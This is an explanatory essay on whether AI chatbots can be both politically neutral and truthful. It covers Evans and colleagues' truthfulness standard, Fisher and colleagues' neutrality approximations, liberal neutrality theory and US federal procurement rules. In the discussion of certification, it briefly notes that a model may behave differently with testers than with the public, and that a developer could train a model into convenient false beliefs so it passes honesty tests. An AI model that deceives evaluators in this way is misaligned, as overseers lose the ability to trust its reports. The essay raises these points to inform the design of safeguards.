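# Can AI Be Politically Neutral and Truthful? The Arguments of Philosophers and AI Researchers

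## What do neutrality and truthfulness ask of an AI model, and when do they conflict?

People judge the answers of AI models, especially chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by whether they are politically neutral and truthful. A politically neutral model does not favour some political viewpoints over others, and a truthful model says only what is true. Political philosophers have disputed since the 1970s whether a state can or should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and AI researchers have borrowed heavily from them. The debate over truthful AI is much more recent. A model can be both neutral and truthful on many questions, but not on all of them.

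A user might ask a chatbot whether human activity causes climate change, and then whether carbon should be taxed. The true answer to the first question is yes: people are warming the planet, mainly by burning coal, oil and gas. That answer says nothing about policy, but it is more welcome to people who want governments to cut emissions than to those who don't, and in the United States Democrats accept it far more readily than Republicans do. Facts alone can't settle the tax question. Economists can estimate how far a tax would cut emissions and what it would cost households, but someone who accepts every estimate may still oppose the tax because they care more about incomes now, or about limits on government, than about damage decades away.

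Factual claims, such as "People are causing climate change," describe how the world is, and evidence could in principle settle them. Value claims, such as "Carbon should be taxed," are about what is good or what ought to be done, and evidence alone does not settle them. (This leaves open whether value claims can be true, which philosophers dispute.) A claim can be factual even when politicians fight over it, as with the claim that a carbon tax would reduce emissions. Some philosophers think facts and values are too entangled to separate cleanly, but even the question of whether people are causing climate change, which ordinarily counts as factual, is difficult for designers to handle. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) sketched a decision tree for choosing how a model should respond to political questions. The tree is easy to apply to "Where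 can I vote?" but, they say, not to the climate question, partly because people could answer the tree's own sorting questions about it differently.

### Truthfulness, honesty and silence

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of a system that makes statements, where S stands for any statement:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
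- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must be truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. A model that learned mostly from essays blaming global warming on the sun would, if it has beliefs at all, believe those essays, and it would be honest but wrong when it told a user that the sun is responsible. A model with the same false belief could also say that people are causing the warming because training rewarded that answer, which would make the statement true but dishonest. Strictly defined, a truthful system never states a falsehood, but no system that says much is always right, so Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

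They would rather hold AI systems to truthfulness than to honesty. Judging honesty requires finding out what a system believes, which is hard to establish for an arbitrary system, while truthfulness can be judged by checking the system's statements against the facts. They also worry that requiring honesty could encourage delusion. If training rewards a model for honesty and also for some convenient falsehood, the model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. A developer could cause this deliberately, for instance under political pressure, and the model would still pass a test of honesty.

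Evans and colleagues propose a deliberately narrow standard of truthfulness. It covers what a system states and almost never requires it to volunteer anything, so a model that declines to discuss the climate does not violate it. Because a model that never said anything would be perfectly truthful but useless, they also want a system to be more likely to state a truth when someone asks for it.

This narrow standard of truthfulness may not catch false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported view as if it were as credible as a well supported one. Fisher and colleagues warn of this under the name "both-sidesism". A model can create false balance using only true sentences. "Many scientists think people are causing the warming, and others disagree" is true, since a few do disagree, but a reader could easily conclude that experts are evenly split. Evans and colleagues describe a wider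 notion, broad truthfulness, which rules out using true statements to mislead and so rules out false balance. They don't base standards on it because it is too vague to specify precisely. The narrow standard may therefore leave developers an easy way to make a model look neutral on the climate.

### What philosophers have meant by neutrality

The political theorist Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates the main meanings of neutrality by dividing a government's decision into the state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the policy's effects. One can ask for neutrality in different parts of the decision.

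Neutrality of intention, which Patten calls neutrality of aim, forbids a state to adopt a policy in order to make one conception of the good life more or less successful. The philosopher John Rawls gave a version of this principle in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he argued that the state should do nothing intended to favour one "comprehensive doctrine" (a whole religious, philosophical or moral outlook) over another.

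A state violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about how valuable a particular way of life is. In Rawls's thought experiment, the original position, people choose principles for their society without knowing their own idea of a good life. According to the entry *Neutrality* in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* (edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, 2014), the case for those principles does not presuppose that any particular idea of a good life is true.

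Neutrality of effect is far more demanding. It forbids any policy that makes one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, unless other policies make up the difference. Almost no policy meets this standard. Free speech and free association make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, and no liberal thinks the state should compensate for this. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, accepts that laws cannot be neutral in their effects on religion and says that liberals ask for neutral aims and justification instead. He adds that the older philosophical defences of liberalism, which are allied with natural science, imply that some religious teachings about the origins of the universe and humankind are false. Factual claims therefore favoured some outlooks over others well before chatbots existed.

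Joseph Raz attacked the idea of a neutral state in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using a stricter notion of neutrality than Rawls did. As Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, a person is neutral in Raz's primary sense only if they can affect the fortunes of both parties, help or hinder them equally, and do so because the effect is equal. Someone whose conduct happens to affect both sides equally is neutral only as a by-product. Raz also separated neutrality from fairness, with an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two quarrelling children each ask their father to take their side. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The father may be neutral, but the younger child has good reason to call him unfair.

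Raz also held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues use this to justify seeking approximate neutrality in AI. The borrowing is awkward, because on Iwasa's reading Raz thought that a state could not achieve or even approximate neutrality between conceptions of the good. Whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose Somalia and Ethiopia are at war and Uruguay trades with neither, though it could have sold both of them a commodity that only one of them lacks. Uruguay is neutral if the baseline is no trade at all, but perhaps not if the baseline is what each side could have had. Iwasa finds in Raz the argument that there is no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Degrees of neutrality still make sense once someone has chosen a baseline, but they are no help in choosing it.

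### The two climate questions again

Suppose the model answers the climate question with a plain yes. If its developer trained it to report what the evidence supports, the answer is neutral in intention, since nobody designed it to help a party. It is also neutral in justification, because it rests on temperature records and the physics of carbon dioxide, not on a view about how people ought to live. But it is not neutral in effect, because it strengthens the case of those who want emissions cut.

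The model could try to offset that effect, as the definition allows, by adding true statements that are less comfortable for supporters of climate policy, such as that a carbon tax raises the price of fuel. But the effects would cancel out only by luck, and a developer determined to make them cancel would eventually have to understate the evidence for human causation, which is false balance. Refusing to answer does not help much either. It has no effect if the baseline is what users already believed, but if the baseline is what they would have learned from an ordinary reference book, it favours whoever gains from their not knowing.

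An answer can depart from equal effect to different degrees. "Yes" departs from it a little, and "yes, so vote for the party that takes it seriously" departs from it much more. Truthfulness requires only the small departure, and only if the model answers.

Truthfulness requires less of the model on the tax question. Any economics the model states must be correct, which can again disappoint one side, but it need not give a verdict. If it says "yes, carbon should be taxed", it has to rely on some ranking of goods, such as putting the interests of future generations above present incomes, so it gives up neutrality of justification without becoming more truthful. If it only sets out the considerations, it can remain neutral in intention and justification, though its effects may still be unequal. Where no carbon tax exists, a public that hears both sides and reaches no decision leaves things as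 they are. This favours the tax's opponents, as neutrality favours the older child in Montefiore's example.

Truthfulness therefore conflicts mainly with neutrality of effect, a standard that Patten and Freeman think even a liberal state cannot meet. But neutral intentions are too weak a test. Patten imagines legislators who establish the majority's church because they expect this to strengthen respect for the state, and who have no opinion on whether its teachings are true. Their policy is plainly not neutral, even though their intentions are. The same would be true of a company that tuned its chatbot towards the opinions of its largest group of customers purely to sell more subscriptions.

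Patten's remedy is a further conception, neutrality of treatment, which depends on the policy itself. A state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25% treats them unequally, whatever its motives and even if nobody changes their habits as a result. A town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket players equally, even if too few people want to play cricket to make up a game. For an AI model, this would mean applying one standard of evidence to every side's factual claims. A model can answer the climate question with a plain yes and meet that standard, but it would fail if it became evasive whenever the evidence counted against environmentalists, even if everything it said were true. Truthfulness is therefore compatible with equal treatment, as it is not with equal effect, but does not guarantee it.

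### From states to companies

Nearly all of this theory concerns governments. Fisher and colleagues devote one sentence to extending it, saying that the abstract principles also apply to private actors such as AI developers. There are better reasons to apply them to AI developers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of public information. It cites research that people click on fewer web links when a search returns an AI summary, and that chatbots can shift opinions in conversation. A handful of companies control the main products. The US government also buys AI models, and an executive order against "woke AI" seeks to limit federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

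Even so, the analogy is weak in several places. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applied his demand for publicly shareable reasons to judges, government officials and candidates for office, and said that it did not apply to civil society "nor to media of any kind". A chatbot is closer to a newspaper than to a supreme court. Rawls based the demand partly on the fact that citizens enter their society by birth and leave it only by death, under laws that coerce them, whereas a user who dislikes one chatbot can open another. Patten argues from fairness, since a state that taxes everyone to promote some people's way of life takes resources that others needed for their own, and no AI company has that power. American law also counts against the analogy. The First Amendment, which Fisher and colleagues cite as a model of neutrality towards speech, binds the government, and they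 acknowledge that private companies have free speech rights of their own.

The remaining argument for neutrality is based on trust. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) holds that neutrality exists to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides of a conflict. It concedes that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy, and argues only that a number of widely used models should be broadly trusted. This claim is more modest than Rawls's and probably better suited to a company. The appeal to trust also affects which kind of neutrality to ask for, because, as the reference entry *Neutrality, Political* points out, the choice between neutral reasons and equal impact must depend on the deeper values behind the demand. Equal treatment may satisfy someone who wants users to make up their own minds, but someone who wants both parties to trust the same chatbot has to care how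 each party receives its answers. On the climate question, one party may react badly to a true answer.

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody knows the true answer. That is fairly safe on the climate question, but in harder cases someone has to apply the standard of truthfulness, and whoever does so gains political power. Who should that be? Another question is whether a model can achieve any version of neutrality, given that equal effect is impossible. Finally, the simplest way to resolve the conflict, being truthful about facts and neutral about values, works only if a model can separate the two, and whether it can is also an open question.

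## Who should decide what counts as true?

Evans and colleagues want two kinds of institution to enforce a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty. A certification body would test an AI system before release and approve it only if it met the standard. After release, when someone challenged a statement, an adjudication body would decide whether that statement, or the system as a whole, had broken the standard.

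Certifiers and adjudicators can each partly make up for the other's weaknesses. Certifiers rely on test questions, and if a system states a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers, they need thousands of questions to measure the rate. The system may also behave differently with testers than with the public, or the developer may release a different system from the one it submitted. Adjudicators examine real conversations, but only recorded ones, and they may never hear about a falsehood that nobody noticed. Evans and colleagues suggest also searching a system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, if the users consent.

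### Negligent falsehoods

Neither body could fairly punish every false statement, because nobody knows every truth. The proposed standard therefore forbids only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Judges can apply this standard without being certain what is true, and it excuses errors that AI of the time had no way of recognising. Each system is judged by what AI of the time could do rather than by its own abilities, since otherwise a company could escape blame by releasing a weak one.

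Evans and colleagues sketch a two-part test for negligent falsehoods. First, evaluators score an AI system's statement for accuracy between 0 and 1, using all the evidence, including any that emerged after the system made the statement. Then a benchmark group of AI systems, trained to approximate the evaluators' scores, rates the same statement. If both scores fall below a set threshold, the statement is a negligent falsehood. If only the evaluators' score is low, the system made a mistake that AI of its time could not be expected to avoid.

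Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a model states that the sun, not human activity, is causing global warming. The evaluators might score this at 0.02 and the benchmark at 0.03, which would clearly make it a negligent falsehood. (These scores and all those below are invented.)

The minimum wage is harder. Evans and colleagues use it as an example of a question on which people can confidently disagree without either side making an obvious error. They suggest that the score for a clear claim could simply be the probability that it is true. But they also think that a statement can be unacceptable even if it is more than 50% likely to be true, when it conveys much more confidence than it deserves. The two ideas can lead to different verdicts:

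| Statement | Probability of truth (evaluators, benchmark) | Verdict | Score counting expressed confidence (evaluators, benchmark) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sun, not human activity, is causing global warming. | 0.02, 0.03 | Negligent | 0.02, 0.03 | Negligent |
| A high minimum wage does not reduce employment. | 0.55, 0.60 | Acceptable | 0.20, 0.25 | Negligent |
| A high minimum wage reduces employment. | 0.45, 0.40 | Negligent | 0.15, 0.15 | Negligent |
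| A high minimum wage probably does not reduce employment, but many economists disagree. | 0.55, 0.60 | Acceptable | 0.85, 0.80 | Acceptable |

If evaluators consider only how probable a claim is, a 55–45 judgement is enough for them to penalise one side of a political dispute and let the other side's claim pass without a caveat. If they also consider how confidently a claim is expressed, they treat the two sides alike. Evans and colleagues clearly intend something like this but give no formula, so evaluators would have to decide how much confidence a plain sentence expresses. Requiring a higher probability for statements without caveats would have a similar effect.

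A simpler way to establish negligence is to compare a statement with those of similar systems. For example, a system that sells hats might claim that they block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one kind. That claim is negligent if nearly every other system would have answered more truthfully. This test fails when every seller has the same reason to let its system exaggerate.

### Caveats and controversial questions

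Where evaluators cannot settle a question, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow almost any opinion that comes with suitable caveats. A model could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They would allow this because a consensus can be wrong, and exploring other views is one way to find out. A model can also be useful on a disputed question without taking a side, for example by reporting every survey of what economists think about the minimum wage and summarising the main arguments.

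Evans and colleagues admit that this rule has drawbacks. Models might surround every claim with caveats, which people would ignore as they ignore terms of service. They expect users to find this irritating and to prefer models that do it less. Users would also have reason to put more trust in a claim without caveats, since it would have had to pass a stricter test. They also admit that caveats may not protect people from highly skilled deception. A possible remedy is to make models state the consensus whenever they contradict it.

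Critics add that a caveat can mislead. If a model that usually gives well-informed answers responds that it has no idea whether people are causing climate change, many listeners will conclude that the evidence is weak. Yet on Evans and colleagues' account, less confidence always makes a statement less likely to count as negligent. A developer worried about both penalties and political complaints would therefore be safest hedging on everything controversial, which would create false balance on climate change. Making the model give the consensus view would fix the climate answer but would help much less with the minimum wage, where economists are divided.

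The best reply is that users can ask follow-up questions, which Evans and colleagues call truthfulness amplification. A user could ask the model, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" To keep up the false impression, the model would have to give an answer that adjudicators could punish. This should work for people who are already suspicious, but the people most at risk probably won't think to ask.

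### Political capture

Evans and colleagues themselves compare a central judge of truth to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They describe how a political group could take control of an adjudication body and appoint sympathetic judges, whose first verdicts would be biased. Later judges would follow those verdicts as precedents, or rely on AI systems that the body had already declared truthful, so the errors would persist after the original judges left. The second part of the test would offer little protection, because the benchmark learns from the evaluators' scores and would learn their bias.

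Capture is also a danger where the evidence is clear, as it is for evolution. Powerful interests care about whether schools teach evolution, just as they care about the minimum wage, where the evidence is ambiguous. The standard would apply only to AI, which limits the harm, but controls on AI speech could spread to people, for instance if everyone came to expect an AI assistant to vouch for whatever its owner said.

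Evans and colleagues propose several safeguards. Verdicts should rest on evidence, not precedent, and judges should treat many of them as provisional and keep re-examining them. A model should be free to make a claim the judges would reject, as long as it adds that they would reject it. There could be several evaluation bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. Having more bodies makes it harder for one group to control them all, but also more likely that some group gains control of at least one. Evans and colleagues don't choose between these designs or decide whether companies, industry bodies or governments should run the system, or whether it should be compulsory.

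Critics doubt that the safeguards are enough. One objection is that judges can reward only what they find credible, whether or not it is true, and developers will train their models to satisfy the judges. If nearly everyone holds a false belief, the judges probably hold it too, and a company gains little by contradicting them and its customers. Evans and colleagues' best defence is that they mainly target severe falsehoods, which any well-informed person would recognise as far from the truth. In such cases, what judges find credible rarely differs from what is true, so the defence works well for scams and invented medical advice. It is weaker for political questions, where well-informed people often disagree about which claims are obviously false.

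Another objection is that certification could do more harm than having no standard. People who know chatbots are unreliable are on their guard, but they might trust one that repeated a party line if an official body had certified it. Defenders can reply that standards could be voluntary, with competing certifiers, and that most questions people ask aren't political. A certifier that is biased about immigration may still be right about drug doses. But competition might give each political camp its own certifier. Decentralised systems have also worked best where events soon expose mistakes. A prediction market on an election is settled within months, but no single event will show what causes an income gap between two groups.

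A more philosophical objection is that societies disagree about what is true. Sixteenth-century judges might have certified a model that recommended leeches for a fever. Evans and colleagues use a minimal notion of truth, on which "leeches cure fevers" is true only if leeches cure fevers, whatever most people think. On this view the judges would have been wrong, and a model allowed to disagree with them if it added caveats could have said so. This answers the claim that truth is just majority opinion, but patients would still have received the certified advice.

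### When the model knows more than its judges

Evans and colleagues argue that evaluators should generally understand every important topic at least as well as the systems they judge. If evaluators can't verify a system's claim, they can either penalise it, which deprives users of the system's better understanding, or accept it, which leaves the system free to lie. This was not a pressing problem in 2021, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost every question.

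AI now solves research problems in mathematics that human experts had failed to solve, and it can read far more of the literature on a subject than any panel of human evaluators could. In mathematics, evaluators can often still check its work, because checking a proof is usually easier than finding one and software can do some of the checking. But to check a model's summary of several hundred studies of the minimum wage, they would have to read the studies themselves or rely on another AI system.

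Evans and colleagues foresaw this and suggested that evaluators could either verify that a developer used training methods known to produce truthful systems or use trusted AI systems to judge untrusted ones. Both approaches need further research, and using AI judges makes capture harder to detect. A government that wanted favourable verdicts could choose or train the judging system instead of appointing sympathetic people.

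The standard also becomes stricter as AI improves, because better benchmark systems recognise more falsehoods, so errors that were excusable in 2021 become negligent. Evans and colleagues wanted standards to rise this way, but they can rise only if the evaluators' scores remain good enough to learn from.

### The US government as judge

The US government has since set its own standard for the AI it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

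- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily find out about them.

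The first principle is close to Evans and colleagues' standard because it concerns what a model states and discourages overconfidence. It includes no test of negligence, although the order requires the government's guidance to take account of technical limitations. The second principle is partly a demand for neutral intentions and partly one for openness. Vendors can show openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to a model.

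The two principles can conflict because of how the order describes DEI. Its description includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, which anyone would consider untruthful. The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. But the description also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and social scientists test factual claims about both. If a user asks whether unconscious bias affects hiring, the first principle requires the model to report the evidence, whatever it shows, but a strict official could treat that answer as ideology under the second. The order also falls short of neutrality of treatment because it names no dogma associated with the right, though the words "such as" would let officials apply the second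 principle to one.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December as memorandum M-26-04, leaves each agency to judge compliance and drops the words "such as DEI". Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way for them to report bad answers. It may also ask for more, such as the results of tests that compare how a model answers paired political prompts. After the purchase, agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for the model's removal.

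This is a rough form of certification and adjudication, both done by the customer. A buyer is entitled to set requirements, and the order does not apply to private sales. But neither document creates an independent body to decide whether a disputed answer was true. There are many judges, which Evans and colleagues thought might make capture harder, but the executive agencies among them all answer to the president whose order they are applying. At the Department of Energy, contracting officers decide how the rules affect a contract, according to the department's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

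The rules were still changing in late 2026. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that banned partisan or ideological judgements and let the government test models against its own benchmarks. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft kept those benchmarks secret and gave no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still resisted a revised draft. The disputed points included the "unbiased AI principles".

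In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Will found that the version that took effect on 19 October dropped the ban on partisan judgements and requires vendors only to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The agency plans to replace the clause with a formal rule after public comment, but has given no date.

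The Pentagon has kept closer to the original order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reminded the military's buyers in a memo of 20 October that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory, and gave them contract language for enforcing both principles. Individual offices may adapt that language to the purpose and risk of each purchase, so two offices could hold the same model to different standards. The budget office's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it.

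## Is political neutrality impossible, and what can be done instead?

The White House wants vendors to supply ideologically neutral models, but Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can build a politically neutral one. Some of their arguments are philosophical and apply to people and governments as much as to AI. Others concern how developers make language models. Most of the arguments show that neutrality is hard to reach or hard to check, not that it is impossible.

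### The philosophical arguments

Fisher and colleagues argue that anyone who tries to be neutral already holds some values, such as tolerance and civility, and so puts some viewpoints ahead of others. This is a sound argument against neutrality that rests on no values, but a weaker one against neutrality between particular opponents. A football referee has to accept the rules but need not favour either team. Similarly, a model that favours tolerance need not take a side on a carbon tax, since supporters and opponents can both accept tolerance. Tolerance becomes partisan only when people disagree about tolerance itself, for example when one party wants to ban a minority religion.

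Fisher and colleagues concede near the end of their paper that neutrality of justification may be possible for those who accept that it depends on values such as tolerance. This kind of neutrality forbids basing a decision on the claim that one way of life is better than others. Their title is therefore too strong, since this is one of the main versions of neutrality.

They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too. A model that always recommended a medium-sized tax would be promoting centrism. But this argument only shows that a model can't be neutral by taking a middle position. A model that declines to recommend a tax, or presents the case for several, takes no position on the spectrum. It still has to choose how much of the spectrum to cover, and a range of views that looks complete in Texas may look narrow in Sweden.

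They also argue that a model can't become neutral by doing nothing, because inaction favours the stronger side. They mention writers who argue that neutrality can worsen racism in the United States, and that a neutral stance in a war often helps the stronger nation. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the candidates in a local election probably helps the incumbent, whose name voters already know. This is a serious objection to neutrality of effect, but it has little force against someone who asks only for neutral justification or equal treatment.

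The last philosophical argument from Fisher and colleagues is that nobody can verify neutrality, because effects are uncertain and no one can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. But a model could be neutral even if nobody could verify it, just as a coin can be fair even though no number of tosses will prove it. They also overstate the difficulty of verifying it. They themselves cite experiments in which politically biased models changed people's opinions and decisions, and researchers who can measure those changes can also estimate whether a model helps one side more than the other. Intentions are harder to establish, although system prompts and instructions to raters provide some evidence of them. Testers can check for equal treatment without knowing a model's effects or its developers' intentions, by asking it about a left-wing claim and a right-wing claim with equally strong support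 and comparing the answers. However, they may struggle to agree on which claims have equally strong support.

### The technical arguments

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and developers usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If the writers or raters lean one way, the model can learn to lean the same way. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, concludes that nobody can build a model without biased human input.

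Biased input doesn't guarantee biased output, however. A 2023 review in *Public Discourse* of a philosophical book on bias gives the example of a court, where two partisan lawyers help a jury reach a fair verdict. It also imagines a pollster who polls only one small city, which happens to match the whole country. A developer can't count on that kind of luck, and opposing biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that most models at the time leaned liberal, which suggests that the biases were not cancelling out. This is a large practical obstacle, but they describe the complete removal of bias as "an unsolved research challenge", which is a weaker claim than saying it can't be done.

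A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so even a system that is neutral on average will sometimes give a one-sided answer, and no developer can promise that every answer will be neutral. Whether these one-sided answers make the system biased depends on how bias is defined.

### Is neutrality the absence of bias?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality both as the absence of bias and as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They treat these as the same thing, but on one leading philosophical account they are different. In *Bias* (2022), Thomas Kelly argues that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. He explains in an excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly that the word comes from lawn bowls, where the "bias" was the weight makers put on one side of a ball to make it curve that way.

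Occasional random lapses are not bias on this account, because they follow no pattern. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Bias* discusses Kelly's example of a referee who calls fouls at random and is therefore incompetent rather than biased. A model that sometimes gives one-sided answers, with no tendency towards either side, is also unreliable rather than biased.

A source can favour one side's claims without being biased. The same review points out that a judge who convicts defendants when the evidence against them is overwhelming, and acquits the others, is not biased against the guilty. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, suggests that one norm in Kelly's account is to believe in accordance with the evidence. A model that says people are causing climate change follows that norm, so it is unbiased in this respect even though one party prefers its claim. A model that always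 gave both parties' factual claims equal weight would be biased, because it would systematically overrate the less supported claim.

Fisher and colleagues could reply that there is also a norm against favouring political sides, and that the plain answer breaks it. Kelly accepts that obeying one norm sometimes requires departing from another, as Kishore (2024) explains in a review of *Bias*. But a norm against favouring either side on a factual question is hard to defend, because a party could then make any true statement biased by denying it. The norm is much more plausible for the carbon tax, where evidence alone can't justify taking a side.

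Kelly's account also explains why people disagree so much about whether a model is neutral, a disagreement that Fisher and colleagues take as a sign that neutrality is subjective. People with opposing politics often disagree about what the correct standard is, or what meets it, so each sees the other as biased. Public Discourse notes that this can happen even when both are equally rational and have the same evidence. This doesn't make both sides right, but it does mean that even a perfectly accurate model would look biased to somebody. Complaints from both parties are therefore poor evidence that a model is biased or that it is neutral.

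The Notre Dame reviewer objects that Kelly seems to count a belief as biased if misleading evidence led to it, because the belief departs from a norm of accuracy. The reviewer sees no bias in people who once followed their evidence and concluded that the sun went round the Earth. The same dispute arises over a model that reasons well from an unrepresentative collection of text. For users, it is probably more useful to call that model biased, as Kelly would, since the model misleads them in the same direction whether the fault lies in its reasoning or in the text.

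Johnson defends a rival account, on which a bias is an assumption that leads to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for instance, interprets shading as if light came from above. Such assumptions can be good or bad, and no machine could learn from examples without making some. On this account an unbiased model is impossible, but for a reason unrelated to politics. Kelly (2025), in *In Defense of Bias*, replies that many typical cases of bias do not involve choosing between conclusions that the evidence leaves open.

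### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues think true neutrality cannot be achieved, so they propose eight approximations, practical techniques for getting closer to it. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's overall behaviour, and one to all the AI systems in use.

| Level | Approximation | Meaning | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | It expresses no biased view | The user learns nothing |
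| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | The user learns something | It can confuse, or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | The user sees a range of opinion | Long answers and false balance |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and describes its bias | The user can allow for the bias | The biased content can still do harm |
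| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats different users and similar topics alike | Consistency | Answers don't fit individual users |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leanings | Answers suit the user | It reinforces what users already think |
| System | System transparency | The developer discloses the system's leanings | Users can choose knowingly | The leanings remain |
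| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different biases coexist | Choice and competition | Contradictory answers and misinformation |

Avoidance is difficult in practice. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the model could reply that schools serve children aged 5 to 18, which is safe but useless. If it replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement. With output transparency, the model states its viewpoint openly. In one of Fisher and colleagues' examples, a model replies that, as a vegan, it does not think eating meat is right.

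Uniform neutrality requires a model to be consistent across users and topics. The model should explain how to register to vote just as helpfully in a conservative state as in a liberal one, and should be similarly positive or negative about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Its individual answers can still be biased, as long as the bias is consistent. Under reflective neutrality, a model mirrors the user's views. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back to them. This approach could appeal to companies because people tend to prefer models that reinforce their views.

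Fisher and colleagues borrow the idea of neutrality through diversity from the "marketplace of ideas", in which good ideas are supposed to win through open competition. They express it as a formula:

Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k

Here Mᵢ(x) is system i's answer to question x, Var measures how much the answers differ, and k is a chosen threshold. Any difference counts, so adding a chatbot that blames global warming on the sun would make the ecosystem more neutral by this measure. The formula also doesn't require balance, so nine left-wing models and one right-wing model could pass if the threshold were low enough.

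For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels. It would show where a system leans on matters such as economic policy, social policy and attitudes to the establishment, and would describe its training data and the people who built and tested it. Each country and language would need its own label. Somebody would also have to choose the measures, and Fisher and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this power, for example by requiring labels to show how far a model supports the current leader. Independent organisations might be fairer, but they have little money and no power to compel companies. The label would also have to separate bias from accuracy, or a model could appear to lean left merely because it reported climate science correctly.

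### How approximations can hide or distort facts

Fisher and colleagues rate the eight approximations on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control they leave to users. Uniform neutrality does best, failing only on user control, while each of the others fails on two criteria. The ratings don't include accuracy, so a technique that made a model less truthful would score lower only if it also did worse on one of the five criteria, such as usefulness or safety.

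A model that refuses or avoids a question can conceal a known fact. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a refusal that stops members of a minority from learning their rights. If a model refuses only when the facts favour one side, its refusals together also bias the whole system.

Pluralism is more likely to distort, since a model that gives each side of the climate question a paragraph creates false balance. The word "reasonable" is supposed to prevent this, but Fisher and colleagues take it from Rawls, who deliberately left it vague. A developer could require substantial evidence for factual views, which would exclude the claim about the sun while keeping both sides of the minimum-wage debate. But the developer would then have to judge evidence, as would the certifiers Evans and colleagues propose.

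Fisher and colleagues' decision tree for choosing a technique shows how easily false balance can arise. A developer first sorts questions by whether the user wants information or an opinion. If the user wants information and the facts are not "contested or debated", the model answers directly. If the facts are contested, the model presents several viewpoints, provided that the user is asking in good faith and a balanced overview is feasible. Fisher and colleagues mention climate change as a typical contested topic, so on a literal reading the model should give a balanced overview of whether people are causing it. They offer the tree only as an illustration and acknowledge that the climate question is hard to handle with it.

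The tree's weakness is that it sorts questions by how much people argue about them. A model may answer the opinion question "Should we have slavery?" directly because there is little debate about it today, but in the United States in 1850, the same rule would have called for a balanced overview. Developers could fix this, at least for factual questions, by considering whether the evidence is divided rather than whether people disagree.

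Reflective neutrality is even riskier if the model mirrors users' factual beliefs as well as their values, because it would then agree with someone who thinks the sun is causing global warming. Uniform neutrality doesn't conflict with truthfulness when it means giving every user the same facts, but it can when it means describing different politicians in similar terms. If one politician had been convicted of fraud and the other had not, an accurate model could not make them sound alike.

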